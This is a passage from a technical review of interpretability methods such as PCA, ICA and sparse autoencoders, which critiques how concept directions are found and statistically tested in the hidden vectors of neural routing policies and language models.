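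They also describe simple estimates for a concept that already has labels. The weights of a linear probe approximate the read direction. The mean hidden vector when the concept is present, minus the mean when it is absent, estimates the write direction. In the worked example, the two means for s₁ are (2, 1) and (−2, −1), so their difference, (4, 2), lies exactly along the write direction. This match depends on s₁ and s₂ being independent.

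### Where a policy can violate the assumptions

Concepts often occur together. In routing, for instance, distant customers might tend to have late deadlines. Suppose s₁ and s₂ in the worked example agree on 75% of inputs, which gives them a correlation of 0.5. Whitening then places them 60 degrees apart, but FastICA can only return perpendicular vectors. If it finds one component at a time, starting with s₁, the second component is (2s₂ − s₁)/√3. This is s₂ with the part predictable from s₁ removed, and its correlation with s₂ is 0.87. The parallel version can instead return two components that each have a correlation of 0.97 with their concept.

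The write directions are a greater concern. When FastICA finds s₁ exactly, its read direction is still correct, but its write direction becomes (2.5, 2), which is (2, 1) plus half of (1, 2). Moving h along this direction to change s₁ would also change s₂ by half as much. The difference in means has the same flaw. A component can therefore match its label perfectly and still be a poor direction for an intervention.

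A policy may also have more concepts than h has numbers. Suppose a third concept in the worked example has the write direction (1, −1). A read direction for s₁ would have to be perpendicular to both (1, 2) and (1, −1), but in two dimensions only the zero vector is perpendicular to both. So no linear method can completely separate s₁ from the other two concepts, and ICA returns two components for three concepts.

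Nonlinear mixing can be harder to notice. Suppose a policy produces

h = s₁(2, 1) + s₁s₂(1, 2),

where s₁ is +1 when an instance has time windows and s₂ is +1 when its routes are open. The product s₁s₂ is +1 when the instance has both properties or neither. This policy produces the same four hidden vectors as the worked example, equally often. ICA returns s₁ and s₁s₂, which are perfectly independent, but neither of them is s₂. The hidden vectors alone can't reveal the difference, so the analyst has to compare the components with labels. The mixture-of-experts layer in UNIMPMOE could cause a related problem if it writes one concept along different directions for different inputs.

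*Blind Signal Separation in the Presence of Gaussian Noise* (2012) points out that Gaussian noise adds to the covariance matrix, so ordinary whitening no longer makes the sources perpendicular. If each number in the worked example had independent noise with a variance of one, the two concepts would end up 73 degrees apart instead of 90. The paper proposes estimating the whitening step from statistics like kurtosis, which Gaussian noise doesn't change. A frozen encoder may not add any random noise, but many weak influences on h can add up to something close to Gaussian noise.

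With a small sample, ICA could also return a list of unusual instances rather than concepts. Given 128 instance vectors and 127 components, every instance has a projection of the whitened data that singles it out and gives the other 127 the same score. Such a projection has a kurtosis of 123, far more than that of a concept present on half the inputs. Keeping fewer principal components before running ICA reduces this risk but may discard a direction that the policy uses. Afifi does not report how many components the ICA step retained.

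### Fitting ICA to a large network

*ICA Lens* (Liu and Han, 2026) is the fullest recent account of fitting ICA to a network's hidden vectors. It covers language models rather than policies, specifically GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B Base. For each layer, Liu and Han recorded one million hidden vectors at randomly chosen words or word fragments in a large collection of text.

Standard FastICA often failed to converge on these data, so Liu and Han made three changes. First, they divided each hidden vector by its length before centring and whitening, since a few very long vectors can dominate the fit. Second, they relaxed the stopping rule. FastICA normally accepts a result only when every component has stopped changing, but they also accepted it when the 95th percentile of the changes was below the threshold, and flagged the components that were still changing. Third, if a layer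 failed both tests, they halved the number of components and tried again, down to a minimum of 16.

With one million vectors, the first two changes raised the number of accepted GPT-2 layers from 2 to 10 out of 12. Dividing by length alone raised it to 8. With 100,000 vectors, the two changes raised the number from 7 to 9. With 1,000 vectors, they raised it from 2 to 9, but GPT-2 Small's hidden vectors have 768 numbers, so the algorithm could easily overfit such a small sample. Acceptance shows only that the algorithm settled, and its components may still not be meaningful.

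Dividing by length changes the write directions, which matters for interventions. In the worked example, (3, 3) becomes (0.71, 0.71) and (1, −1) becomes (0.71, −0.71). ICA still recovers s₁ and s₂, but the write direction for s₁ is now along (1, 0), 27 degrees from the original (2, 1). Liu and Han's write directions likewise apply to the normalised vectors, so an analyst who wanted to change the original h would have to account for the normalisation first.

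To test whether people could interpret the components, Liu and Han drew 50 converged components at random from each model. Annotators gave 127 of the 150 a high-confidence label, such as "After", "Scientific research, Citation" or "Gaming language". A second annotator then wrote new text to test each of these labels, and judged 121 supported and 6 partially supported. Testing a label on new text is more demanding than reading the strongest examples, but the second annotator had already seen the label. Liu and Han describe the annotators only as experts and do not say how many there were or whether they did the annotating themselves.

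The audit also had no baseline, such as random directions, principal components or features from another method labelled under the same rules, so we can't tell from the 85% rate how much ICA contributed. Of the 150 components, 54 responded mainly to a particular word or set of words. These have no obvious equivalent in the hidden vectors of a routing policy, so the rate may not carry over to one.

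Two further tests compared ICA with other methods, including the sparse autoencoder, a separate network that learns to rebuild each hidden vector from a few entries in a large dictionary of directions. In the first test, Liu and Han selected the components that best distinguished a topic, such as world news, and trained a probe on those alone. Averaged over eight datasets and two layers of each model, ICA consistently beat PCA and was competitive with published sparse autoencoders. Liu and Han plot the results without listing the values, so the size of the advantage is hard to judge.

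In the second test, an intervention, Liu and Han set the components most associated with a topic to zero and measured how much the probe for that topic changed compared with the probes for other topics. ICA did better than sparse autoencoders with a small or moderate number of components removed, but sparse autoencoders could do better with many removed. The comparison did not include PCA. The test measured changes in probes rather than in the model's own output, so it doesn't show that the model used the removed information. Liu and Han caution against relying on this test alone because other researchers have found it sensitive to its settings.

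In 2023, Cunningham and colleagues compared sparse autoencoders with simpler methods, including ICA, on language models and found the autoencoder features easier to interpret. Liu and Han respond that this comparison used a standard FastICA program, which performs poorly on such data. That could plausibly explain part of the gap, but Liu and Han's audit did not label sparse autoencoder features in the same way, so their results complicate the earlier finding without directly reversing it.

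Liu and Han also acknowledge that ICA can return no more components than h has numbers, while a sparse autoencoder can have many more. If ICA needs fewer components than h has numbers to converge on a layer, R is not square and has no ordinary inverse. The write directions then come from a pseudoinverse, which is an approximation when h varies outside the retained components. They leave steering a model with ICA directions to future work.

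### Two kinds of stability

An analyst can test whether components are stable by rerunning ICA on the same hidden vectors, which checks the algorithm and the sample, or by training the policy again, which checks the policy.

Rerunning ICA is useful because FastICA starts from random vectors and may find different components each time. *Icasso* (Himberg et al., 2004) runs FastICA many times with new random starts, resampled data or both. It measures the similarity of two components by the absolute correlation between their scores, because their signs are arbitrary, and groups similar components into clusters. A reliable component appears in nearly every run and forms a tight cluster, well separated from the others. *Icasso* rates each cluster by the average similarity within it minus the average similarity to components outside it. Liu and Han's "stable" flag is weaker because it only indicates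 that a component stopped changing within a single run.

Close eigenvalues are a problem for PCA but not for ICA. If h were (s₁, s₂), the two eigenvalues would be equal, but ICA would still find the two concepts. ICA cannot reliably separate two or more sources that are nearly Gaussian, because rotating those components barely changes how Gaussian they are.

Training the policy again from a different random seed is a more demanding test. The numbers in h have no fixed meaning across policies, so comparing directions by the angle between them no longer works. For example, a second policy could behave identically to the first but store the two numbers in h in the opposite order, so that the write direction for s₁ would be (1, 2) instead of (2, 1). The analyst instead runs both policies on the same instances, correlates the scores, and chooses the one-to-one pairing with the largest total absolute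 correlation, reversing signs where necessary.

Even within a single network, angles can understate agreement. Liu and Han matched each ICA component to the nearest sparse autoencoder direction by cosine, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. For GPT-2's "After" component, the best cosine was 0.44, yet the matching feature was the most active autoencoder feature on the component's strongest example.

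Either test needs a reference value, because the best of many matches can look good by chance. In a 15-dimensional whitened space, a random direction typically has a correlation of about 0.5 with the closest of 15 perpendicular components. Two policies could therefore represent the same information in 15 dimensions along unrelated axes and still produce matches of about 0.5. Only correlations well above 0.5 would show that the axes themselves are stable.

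A component may also be stable because of the inputs. McInroe and colleagues showed with random-weight policies that h can have structure before training, so components might match across retrained policies simply because the policies received the same instances. The analyst can check this by matching components across untrained policies as well.

Afifi measured the stability of the PCA and ICA directions across seeds and concluded that the leading axes came from the trained encoder rather than from the random initialisation of PCA or ICA. That conclusion combines stability across retrained policies with stability across reruns on one policy. Agreement between retrained policies would be good evidence that an axis is reproducible, but rerunning ICA on one policy tests the effect of its random starts directly. Standard PCA has no random starts. Afifi doesn't explain how the directions were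 matched, and the preprint's only stability figures come from the decoder study, where explanations from two retrained policies agreed on the most important customer only about half the time. That result doesn't directly measure the stability of the encoder's axes, but it is a reason not to assume they are stable.

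## Matching axes to labelled concepts

To find out what an axis represents, the analyst correlates its PCA or ICA scores with the labelled properties in the concept bank, a table with one row per input and one column per property.

### Building a concept bank

Afifi's bank for whole instances contains constraint indicators and derived descriptors. An indicator is 1 if the instance has a particular constraint, such as open routes or time windows, and 0 if it doesn't. A descriptor summarises some other property of the instance. The preprint's descriptors are compactness, clustering, outliers, capacity pressure and combined tension.

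Indicators are exact and take almost no effort to collect, but they can only test a rule that some instances have and others lack. In RL4CO's *MTVRP*, a public generator of routing problems, all 16 versions have a capacity limit, so the capacity indicator is always 1. Its standard deviation is zero, so its correlation with any axis is undefined. To study capacity, an analyst needs a graded label, such as total demand divided by one vehicle's capacity.

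An indicator also can't separate a rule from whatever else changes with it. When an instance has no time windows, the time-window fields in the policy's input still need some value, so an axis that matches the indicator may only reflect that filler value. The indicator can't show whether the axis responds to how tight the windows are, either.

Descriptors can measure degree, but the result depends on the chosen formula. Suppose capacity pressure is total demand divided by the capacity of one vehicle, while the policy has an axis that tracks how full the last vehicle would be. At a pressure of 4.9 the last vehicle is 90% full, and at 5.1 it is 10% full. If demand varies widely between instances, the axis will barely correlate with capacity pressure, and the analyst might wrongly conclude that the axis is unrelated to capacity. Afifi names the descriptors without giving formulas, so a weak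 match with one of them is hard to interpret.

A bank can also lack columns for combinations of labels. In the nonlinear mixing example above, ICA returned s₁s₂, the product of the labels for time windows and open routes. This component has zero correlation with either label, so the analyst would recognise it only if the bank had a column for the product. With four optional rules, adding every product increases the number of columns from 4 to 15, and each new column adds another chance of a false match.

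The choice of concepts in the bank can affect which policy looks best. Afifi scores predictions with F1, which combines the share of positive predictions that are correct with the share of actual positives that are found, and macro-F1, which averages F1 over the classes. On constraints, the graph encoders have a macro-F1 of 0.36 to 0.50, compared with 0.22 to 0.23 for ATT. On the derived descriptors, all six variants score between 0.56 and 0.60. At predicting whether two customers share a route, ATT does as well as the graph encoders or slightly better.

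The label for whether two customers share a route also depends on whose routes the analyst uses. Zhang and colleagues take it from the optimal solution, so it is the same for every policy. Labels that describe a policy's own behaviour must be collected again whenever the policy changes. For this reason, *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which studies an agent that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, uses a separate dataset for each stage of training.

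### Computing and reading the correlations

For a score z and a label c, the correlation over n inputs is

r = Σᵢ (zᵢ − z̄)(cᵢ − c̄) / √(Σᵢ (zᵢ − z̄)² Σᵢ (cᵢ − c̄)²).

It ranges from −1 to 1. In the worked example, the PC1 score is 3(s₁ + s₂)/√2. Its covariance with s₁ is 3/√2 and its standard deviation is 3, so the correlation is 1/√2, or 0.71. The full table is:

| Axis | s₁ | s₂ |
|---|---|---|
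| PC1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| PC2 | 0.71 | −0.71 |
| First ICA component | 1 | 0 |
| Second ICA component | 0 | 1 |

The analyst should read the table both across its rows and down its columns. In the PC1 row, PC1 matches both concepts equally well, so naming it after either would be misleading. In the s₁ column, PC2 matches s₁ as well as PC1 does.

PCA scores are uncorrelated, so the squared correlations between one concept and all the principal components sum to at most 1. Here they are 0.5 and 0.5. A concept that correlates almost perfectly with one component therefore can't correlate strongly with any other. The same limit applies to ICA components computed from whitened data.

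### What the routing axes matched

Afifi plots the correlations for the first eight principal components of each encoder, averaged over the two decoders. ATT's PC1 has a correlation of −1.00 with route openness. The minus sign only means that PC1 happens to point towards closed routes. In the graph encoders, PC1 has a correlation of about 0.98 with time windows. The correlations for the two decoders can't differ much here, because two correlations that average 0.98 must both be at least 0.96.

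These are very close matches for directions that PCA found without labels. They suggest that the hidden vectors vary most with route openness in ATT and with time windows in the graph encoders. They don't show that ATT ignores time windows, or that either decoder relies on its encoder's PC1.

However, the preprint is inconsistent about time windows. Its text says that concepts related to time windows are spread over several components, but the figure caption gives the correlation of 0.98 with PC1. A correlation of 0.98 means PC1 accounts for 96% of the label's variance. That leaves 4% for all the other components, so none of them could have a correlation above 0.20 with the same label in the same policy. Afifi doesn't specify which labels or policy the text refers to, but both statements could be true if it refers to other labels, such as the tightness of the windows, or to ATT, whose PC1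 follows route openness.

The results for route openness are harder to reconcile. ATT's F1 is only 0.48 with the HARD-MASK decoder and 0.50 with RECOURSE, compared with 0.99 to 1.00 for the graph encoders. Coin flips would score about 0.50 if half the instances had open routes. But if ATT's PC1 has a correlation of −1.00 with route openness, the PC1 scores fall into two narrow, widely separated groups, one for open routes and one for closed. A single cut-off on PC1 would then classify almost every instance correctly, and a linear probe could learn that cut-off.

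The way F1 was measured may be part of the problem, but this explanation is weak. The text presents the table as supervised results, which suggests probes, while the caption attributes some of the scores to k-means, an algorithm that sorts vectors into clusters without labels. Clusters can miss a property that a probe would find. However, k-means tends to split data along directions of high variance, and PC1 has the highest variance.

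A copying error is another possibility, because in both ATT rows the F1 on route openness is identical to the normalised mutual information, a separate measure of how well the clusters agree with the constraint labels. The match could also be a coincidence.

The preprint doesn't link to any code or supplement that would settle either question. *Constraint-Anchored Attribution* (Afifi, 2026), released in May, includes code, but for a different method that traces individual decisions back to constraints. A plot of ATT's PC1 scores for the 128 instances, coloured by route openness, would probably resolve the conflict over F1. For time windows, separate correlations for all six variants and a definition of each label would help. Without these, the −1.00 for ATT is best treated as unconfirmed.

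### How large a match can arise by chance

If an axis and a concept are unrelated, their correlation over 128 instances varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 1/√127, or 0.09. But an analyst who looks for the best match in a table picks the largest of many such correlations.

Suppose the table has 8 axes and 12 concepts, and its 96 correlations are independent. The largest has an even chance of staying below a value x if each correlation stays below x, ignoring sign, with a probability of 0.5^(1/96), or 99.3%. With 128 instances, x is about 0.24. The same calculation for other searches gives:

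| Search | Typical largest correlation under pure noise |
|---|---|
| 128 instances, 96 comparisons | 0.24 |
| 128 instances, 1,152 comparisons | 0.30 |
| 13 independent samples, 96 comparisons | 0.70 |

Testing 12 concepts against 8 PCA and 8 ICA axes in all six routing variants would require 1,152 comparisons. The three robot episodes discussed earlier were equivalent to roughly 13 independent samples, assuming the concept changes as slowly as the hidden vectors.

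Chance can't plausibly explain correlations of −1.00 or 0.98. It matters more for the weaker correlations in the table, and any claim that a concept is spread over several axes depends on those. If the true correlation between time windows and PC1 is 0.98, their correlation with any other component can be at most 0.20, which is less than the largest value that noise would typically produce.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives an example of such false matches. Its title refers to a 2009 study that scanned a dead salmon's brain while showing it photographs of people. A standard analysis found regions that appeared to respond to the people's emotions. The 2025 paper applies PCA to a BERT language model with random weights, using 300 sentences from film reviews. Several components at various layers correlated with whether a review was positive at p < 0.05, meaning that noise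 alone would produce a correlation that large in less than 5% of single comparisons. The results were deliberately not corrected for the number of comparisons, and according to the paper, the correlations would probably not remain significant after correction.

The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the significance threshold by the number of comparisons, so 96 comparisons lower it from 0.05 to about 0.0005. For 128 instances, this raises the smallest significant correlation from 0.17 to 0.30. Without the correction, about five of the 96 correlations would pass by chance. For a property of the whole instance, treating the 6,400 customer vectors as independent cases would wrongly lower the smallest significant correlation to about 0.04, even after correction.

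In *Constraint-Anchored Attribution*, Afifi uses this correction when searching for a small set of customers that is enough to preserve a policy's choice. Correcting for up to 25 candidate sets raises the number of samples per test from 29 to 70. The encoder study doesn't report a correction for its correlation table.

Bonferroni is stricter than necessary when the concepts or axes overlap. To avoid this, the analyst can shuffle the labels across instances, keeping each instance's labels together to preserve the correlations between concepts. After each shuffle, the analyst recomputes the whole table and records the largest correlation. After 1,000 shuffles, a real match should exceed at least 95% of the recorded values. This method doesn't require the scores to be normally distributed.

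The analyst can also choose matches on one half of the instances and test them on the other half, without refitting the axes. With 64 instances in each half, the best of 96 noise correlations would typically be about 0.33 in the first half. In the second half, that same correlation would average zero and usually stay between −0.25 and 0.25. For rollouts, the split should keep whole episodes together, because neighbouring steps are so similar that a chance match could carry over. *When Does Reward Teach State?* (Allchin, 2026) splits its probe data this way.

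### When one axis matches two concepts

Labels in a concept bank often overlap. Combined tension, for example, presumably rises with capacity pressure, so an axis that matches one will probably match the other.

Partial correlation can help to separate them. It measures the correlation between an axis z and a concept b after removing the part of each that a linear function of another concept, a, can predict:

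r(z, b | a) = (r_zb − r_za r_ab) / √((1 − r_za²)(1 − r_ab²)).

Suppose an axis has a correlation of 0.8 with capacity pressure and 0.5 with combined tension, and the two labels have a correlation of 0.6 with each other. The axis's correlation with combined tension falls to 0.02/0.48 = 0.04 when we control for capacity pressure, while its correlation with capacity pressure is still 0.72 when we control for combined tension. The axis therefore appears to follow capacity pressure, and its match with combined tension comes from the overlap between the labels.

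Partial correlation works poorly when two labels are nearly the same. If their correlation is 0.95, less than 10% of the variation in one is independent of the other, so 128 instances provide little evidence for telling them apart. Partial correlation also removes only linear relationships. *Optimizing Prompts for Large Language Models* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) addresses a similar problem, in which a prompt may look effective because people used it on easy questions. The paper uses flexible machine-learning models to remove what a question's characteristics predict before estimating the prompt's effect. An analyst could do the same with overlapping concepts, although 128 instances would be a small sample for fitting such models.

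Controlling for the wrong label can also create a match. Suppose combined tension is the sum of capacity pressure and time-window tightness, which are independent and have equal variance. An axis that measures capacity pressure has zero correlation with tightness. Controlling for combined tension changes that correlation to −1, because at any fixed total, tightness falls by as much as pressure rises. A label computed from other labels in the bank is therefore a poor control.

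Where possible, it is better to sample instances so that the labels are uncorrelated from the start. When RL4CO generates all 16 versions, it includes each optional rule with a probability of 0.5. If it draws the rules independently, 128 instances contain eight of each version on average, but the correlation between two indicators still typically has a magnitude of around 0.09. Choosing exactly eight instances of each version makes this correlation zero.

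RL4CO also has a setting that never combines the optional rules. If the basic problem and the four versions with one extra rule were equally common, the indicators for any two rules would have a correlation of −0.25. An axis that perfectly followed the time-window indicator would then have a correlation of −0.25 with the open-route indicator.

Descriptors are harder to balance because an analyst can't switch them on and off. Drawing customers' locations independently of their demands would at least separate compactness from capacity pressure. To test an earlier match on a new sample, the analyst should keep the original axes and compute the new instances' scores on them.

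### Comparing with an untrained network

Even a match far too strong to be chance can have nothing to do with training. A network computes its hidden vectors from its inputs, so a property that dominates the inputs may also dominate the hidden vectors, whatever the weights are. To check for this, the analyst repeats the whole analysis on the same architecture with random weights.

The 2021 robot-arm study by McInroe and colleagues is now mainly of historical interest. Their untrained policy grouped situations by reward when it received learned codes, but not when it received images. The codes came from a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and reconstruct images. The grouping appeared with four methods of choosing the random weights, but McInroe and colleagues judged it by eye from three-dimensional plots, so the study can't show how much structure training added.

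The routing results need this control because the open-route flag is one of the policy's inputs. Suppose an untrained encoder copies the flag into every customer's vector as +1 or −1, while the vector's other entries each have a variance of 1 and vary independently between customers. If open and closed routes are equally common, averaging over 50 customers leaves the flag's variance at 1 but reduces the variance of each other entry to 1/50. PC1 would then match route openness almost perfectly without training. Time windows could have a similar effect, since adding them changes every customer's input. Real encoders mix their inputs more thoroughly, and Afifi may have pooled the customers differently, so this calculation only shows that such a match is possible.

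Afifi reports a random-weight control for the decoder study but not for the encoder's axes. In the decoder study, disturbing the input for the customer rated most important to a choice changed the action 47% of the time in trained ATT policies and 27% of the time in ATT policies with random weights. For UNIMP, the figures were 49% and 12%. Much of ATT's apparent sensitivity therefore comes from its architecture and inputs. The test doesn't measure correlation with PC1, but its result is a good reason to check ATT's axes against random weights too.

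The analyst could run several randomly initialised copies of the encoder on the same 128 instances, fit PCA to each and record the best correlation with every concept. If the untrained copies reached 0.97 for time windows, a correlation of 0.98 in the trained encoder would be little evidence that training had produced the match. The trained decoder might still use that axis, so this control can't replace an intervention.

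*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends this kind of comparison because some results are large compared with chance but not compared with a randomised network. It reports that formally testing probes against randomised networks removed some false discoveries and substantially reduced the remaining effects. It also suggests comparing against partly reset networks, partly trained networks, or randomly rotated hidden vectors. Rotation wouldn't be a useful control for the correlation table, because the PCA axes would rotate with the vectors and the scores would stay the same, apart from arbitrary signs.

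A weaker but easier control is to test the hidden vectors before the network has done much processing. Zhang and colleagues did this with AM, one of their three travelling-salesman policies. A probe that could use products of the numbers in the first hidden vectors accounted for 71% of the variation in distance, but scored only 0.52 at telling the optimal next stop from a nearby one, barely better than guessing. After AM's third encoder layer, the same kind of probe accounted for 93% of the variation in distance and scored 0.83 at identifying the optimal stop. Much of the information about distance was therefore easy to extract from the start, while the information about the optimal stop became easy to extract only after further processing.

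Testing partly trained policies can show whether an axis matches a concept more closely as the policy improves. *Probing Neural TSP Representations for Prescriptive Decision Support* (2026) trained probes on travelling-salesman policies to answer planning questions, such as which stop would be best to remove. The probes became more accurate as the policies became better at the original problem.

Allchin provides a more controlled example. A small recurrent policy sees a sequence of symbols, chooses about half of them, and receives a reward if the number of 1s ends up even. The network can report whether the count is odd or even with 100% accuracy when trained directly to do so. When it is trained on the reward alone with a weak learning algorithm, a probe predicts the answer only 1 to 2 percentage points better than always guessing the more common one. A stronger algorithm raises this advantage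 to 13 to 20 points.

In a similar task that requires counting in threes, Allchin trained the policy with the weak algorithm for five times as long. The probe's advantage rose from 2 to 34 points, and the success rate rose from 51% to 95% of the best possible. Because the architecture and the rules of the task stayed the same, these increases are good evidence that training produced the representation. However, a better policy also visits different states, which can be easier or harder to predict.

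## Telling a concept on one axis from a concept spread over many

A correlation near 1 between an axis and a concept leaves almost nothing for the other axes to explain. A correlation of 0.45 could mean that the axis holds all of the linear information about the concept in h, or that other axes hold some of it too. Afifi computes two scores to tell these cases apart.

### The two scores

The single-axis score, which Afifi calls the axis-unique score, is the largest absolute correlation between a concept and any one axis. The subspace score is the correlation between the concept and the linear combination of k axes that best fits it. If both scores are high, the concept has axis-aligned coding, meaning that one axis carries most of it. If the single-axis score is low but the subspace score is high, the concept has distributed coding. If both are low, those axes contain little linear information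 about the concept.

For PCA and ICA, a simple formula connects the two scores. Let c be the concept and z₁ to zₖ the scores on k axes, all scaled to have mean zero and variance one. Let rⱼ be the correlation between c and zⱼ. Because the scores are uncorrelated, the best coefficient for each is its own correlation with c, so the best linear prediction of c is

ĉ = r₁z₁ + r₂z₂ + … + rₖzₖ.

The variance of ĉ is r₁² + … + rₖ², and its covariance with c is the same sum. The subspace score R is this covariance divided by the standard deviation of ĉ, which gives

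R² = r₁² + r₂² + … + rₖ².

Suppose a concept has a correlation of 0.45 with each of four axes. The best single axis explains 0.45² = 20% of its variance. The four together explain 81%, so the subspace score is 0.90. An analyst who looked only at single axes would badly underestimate how much information h contains about the concept.

Afifi uses the gap between the single-axis score and the subspace score to diagnose distributed coding, and here that gap is 0.45. But the gap also depends on how decodable the concept is. If the four correlations were 0.2 instead, the scores would be 0.2 and 0.4 and the gap only 0.2, although the concept would be spread just as evenly. Dividing the squared single-axis score by the squared subspace score avoids this problem because it gives the best axis's share of the explained variance, which is 25% in both cases.

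The formula doesn't work for individual neurons, the separate numbers in h, because they are usually correlated, so the analyst has to fit a regression instead. Suppose one neuron's value is c + e and another's is e, where e is independent of c and has the same variance. Their correlations with c are 0.71 and 0, so the formula gives 0.5. But subtracting the second neuron from the first gives c exactly, so the true subspace score is 1.

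### Why the basis matters

ICA rotates the whitened PCA scores. If r is the vector of correlations between a concept and the PCA scores, the vector for the ICA components is Wr, where W is the rotation. Rotating a vector doesn't change its length, so the sum of the squared correlations stays the same. PCA and ICA therefore give the same subspace score when k includes all the retained axes, but the scores can differ when k is smaller.

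The largest entry in the list can depend heavily on the choice of axes. For s₁ in the worked example, it is 0.71 with PCA and 1 with ICA. With the neurons as axes, it is 2/√5 = 0.89, which is the correlation between s₁ and the first number in h, 2s₁ + s₂.

| Basis | What determines the axes | Single-axis score for s₁ | Subspace score with both axes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | The network's own coordinates | 0.89 | 1.00 |
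| PCA | Variance over the sampled inputs | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| ICA | Non-Gaussian shape of the projections | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The concept and the hidden vectors are the same in every row, so whether s₁ counts as distributed depends entirely on the basis. A claim that a policy encodes a concept in a distributed way is therefore incomplete without a stated basis.

Any concept has a basis that puts all of its linear information on one axis. For the concept with four correlations of 0.45, rotating the axes until the first one points along ĉ changes the correlations to 0.90, 0, 0 and 0. A linear probe does the same thing when it finds a direction for a label. A more informative test is whether a basis found without labels can line up with many concepts at once.

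### The mixture-of-experts result

Afifi reports that UNIMPMOE, the encoder with a mixture-of-experts layer, trails UNIMP on single axes for several constraint families. With a subspace for each concept instead of a single axis, UNIMPMOE comes within about 0.04 of UNIMP. Afifi concludes that UNIMPMOE contains no less information about the constraints but spreads it over more axes.

Some other results in the preprint fit this reading. UNIMPMOE produces slightly better routes than UNIMP, so it doesn't appear to have lost information it needs. Its average gap to the best known solutions is 1.39% under HARD-MASK, compared with 1.54% for UNIMP, and 2.78% under RECOURSE, compared with 2.91%. Both encoders also have a macro-F1 of 0.36 on the constraints under HARD-MASK.

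Under RECOURSE, however, UNIMPMOE has a macro-F1 of 0.43 and UNIMP has 0.50. If these scores come from k-means clusters, as the table's caption indicates, the choice of axes can't explain the difference. K-means uses only the distances between hidden vectors, and rotating the axes doesn't change them. Some of the gap between the encoders may therefore be real.

The subspace comparison is also weaker than it looks, because adding axes can never lower the score on the data used to fit it. With 128 instances, a concept that has nothing to do with h would typically get these scores:

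| Number of axes (k) | Typical subspace score under pure noise |
|---|---|
| 4 | 0.18 |
| 15 | 0.34 |
| 32 | 0.50 |
| 64 | 0.71 |
| 127 | 1.00 |

These values come from √(k/127), where k is the number of axes. With enough axes, any two encoders would come within 0.04 of each other. Even pure noise looks like distributed coding, because with 15 axes its best single correlation would typically be about 0.18 and its subspace score 0.34. Computing both scores on held-out instances, as with single matches, avoids this. Afifi reports neither k nor a held-out split for these scores.

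How much the 0.04 gap matters also depends on where it falls on the scale. Scores of 0.54 and 0.50 leave 71% and 75% of the variance unexplained, a minor difference. Scores of 0.98 and 0.94 leave 4% and 12%, so the weaker encoder's unexplained variance is almost three times as large.

Even if the subspace scores are sound, the single-axis gap could come from PCA rather than the experts. Suppose one encoder produces h = s₁(2, 0) + s₂(0, 1), and another produces the hidden vectors in the worked example. PCA gives s₁ a single-axis score of 1 in the first and 0.71 in the second. Both encoders contain the same two concepts, and ICA would give each its own axis in both. PCA spreads s₁ over more than one axis in the second encoder only because that encoder's write directions aren't perpendicular. Close eigenvalues can have a similar effect, since the principal axes may then fall anywhere within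 a plane.

An ICA-only comparison would help to rule this out. Afifi computes the scores on "PCA/ICA components" but doesn't give separate results for ICA, which could differ. For example, suppose a gate sends half of the inputs to one expert, which writes a concept s along (1, 0), and the other half to a second expert, which writes s along (0, 1). If s is +1 or −1 equally often for each expert, the four possible hidden vectors are (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). Each neuron has a correlation of 0.71 with s, so the concept looks distributed over the neurons. But the two neurons' values always add up to s, and ICA finds this sum as one component and their difference as the other. ICA can therefore find a single axis for a concept that a mixture of experts writes along several directions.

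That result depends on having only two experts. With three experts writing s along mutually perpendicular directions, four projections would be equally far from Gaussian. Only one of them is s, and no two are perpendicular, so ICA could return at most one of them exactly. A low ICA score for UNIMPMOE would be consistent with this kind of coding but wouldn't prove it.

The result also can't apply to every constraint if the reported correlation of 0.98 between PC1 and time windows holds for UNIMPMOE, because the time-window label would then lie almost entirely on one axis. Afifi doesn't name the families for which UNIMPMOE trails, so it's unclear which constraints the claim of distributed coding covers.

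### Do trained networks favour particular axes?

The analyst's choice of method determines the PCA and ICA bases, but the neuron basis is part of the network, and training could align it with concepts. How likely this is depends on what the network does with the neurons. *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) gives the example of a network with two linear layers, f(x) = W₂W₁x. Multiplying the hidden vector by any rotation O, and the next layer's weights by O⁻¹, leaves the output unchanged, because W₂O⁻¹OW₁x = W₂W₁x. A single neuron in such a network could therefore represent any direction in the hidden space.

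A nonlinear function applied to each neuron separately breaks this symmetry. ReLU, a common one, replaces negative numbers with zero, so it turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). But if we first rotate (1, −1) by 45 degrees, we get (√2, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) again. ReLU therefore treats the neuron axes differently from other axes. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) calls a basis privileged if the architecture pushes features to align with it, but notes that features often don't.

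The classic test is to rotate a trained network's hidden vectors and see whether concepts become harder to find on single axes. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) did this in *Network Dissection* with AlexNet, an early image network that they had trained to recognise places. For each of the 256 units in its last convolutional layer, they marked the image regions where the unit was most active and compared these with regions people had labelled, such as lamps or grass. A unit counted as a detector for a concept if the overlap, divided by the total area the two regions covered, was above 0.04. A random rotation reduced the number of different concepts with a detector by 80%, and smaller rotations reduced it by less. The rotated vectors contained the same information, since a later layer could undo the rotation. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) repeated the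 full rotation on two AlexNets with different training data and found a large drop in both.

This contradicted earlier work that had found no difference between single units and random combinations of them. But a favoured axis doesn't have to match a concept that people have named. Separately trained networks might also develop similar neurons. *Soft Matching Distance* (2023) calls this the convergent basis hypothesis and contrasts it with the hypothesis that networks share a geometry but have arbitrary axes. It found that the axes of image networks with different architectures and training data matched better than chance. *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks* (Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025), a conference abstract, extended this to brains. It reported consistent axes between individuals and between brains and networks that process the same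 kind of input.

The largest recent test on language models found a much weaker preference. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) studied 12 models from six families. To compute a held-out single-axis score, they found the neuron that best matched each target on one set of inputs, then measured its correlation with the target on another set. They repeated this after random rotations and after a rotation optimised to maximise the score.

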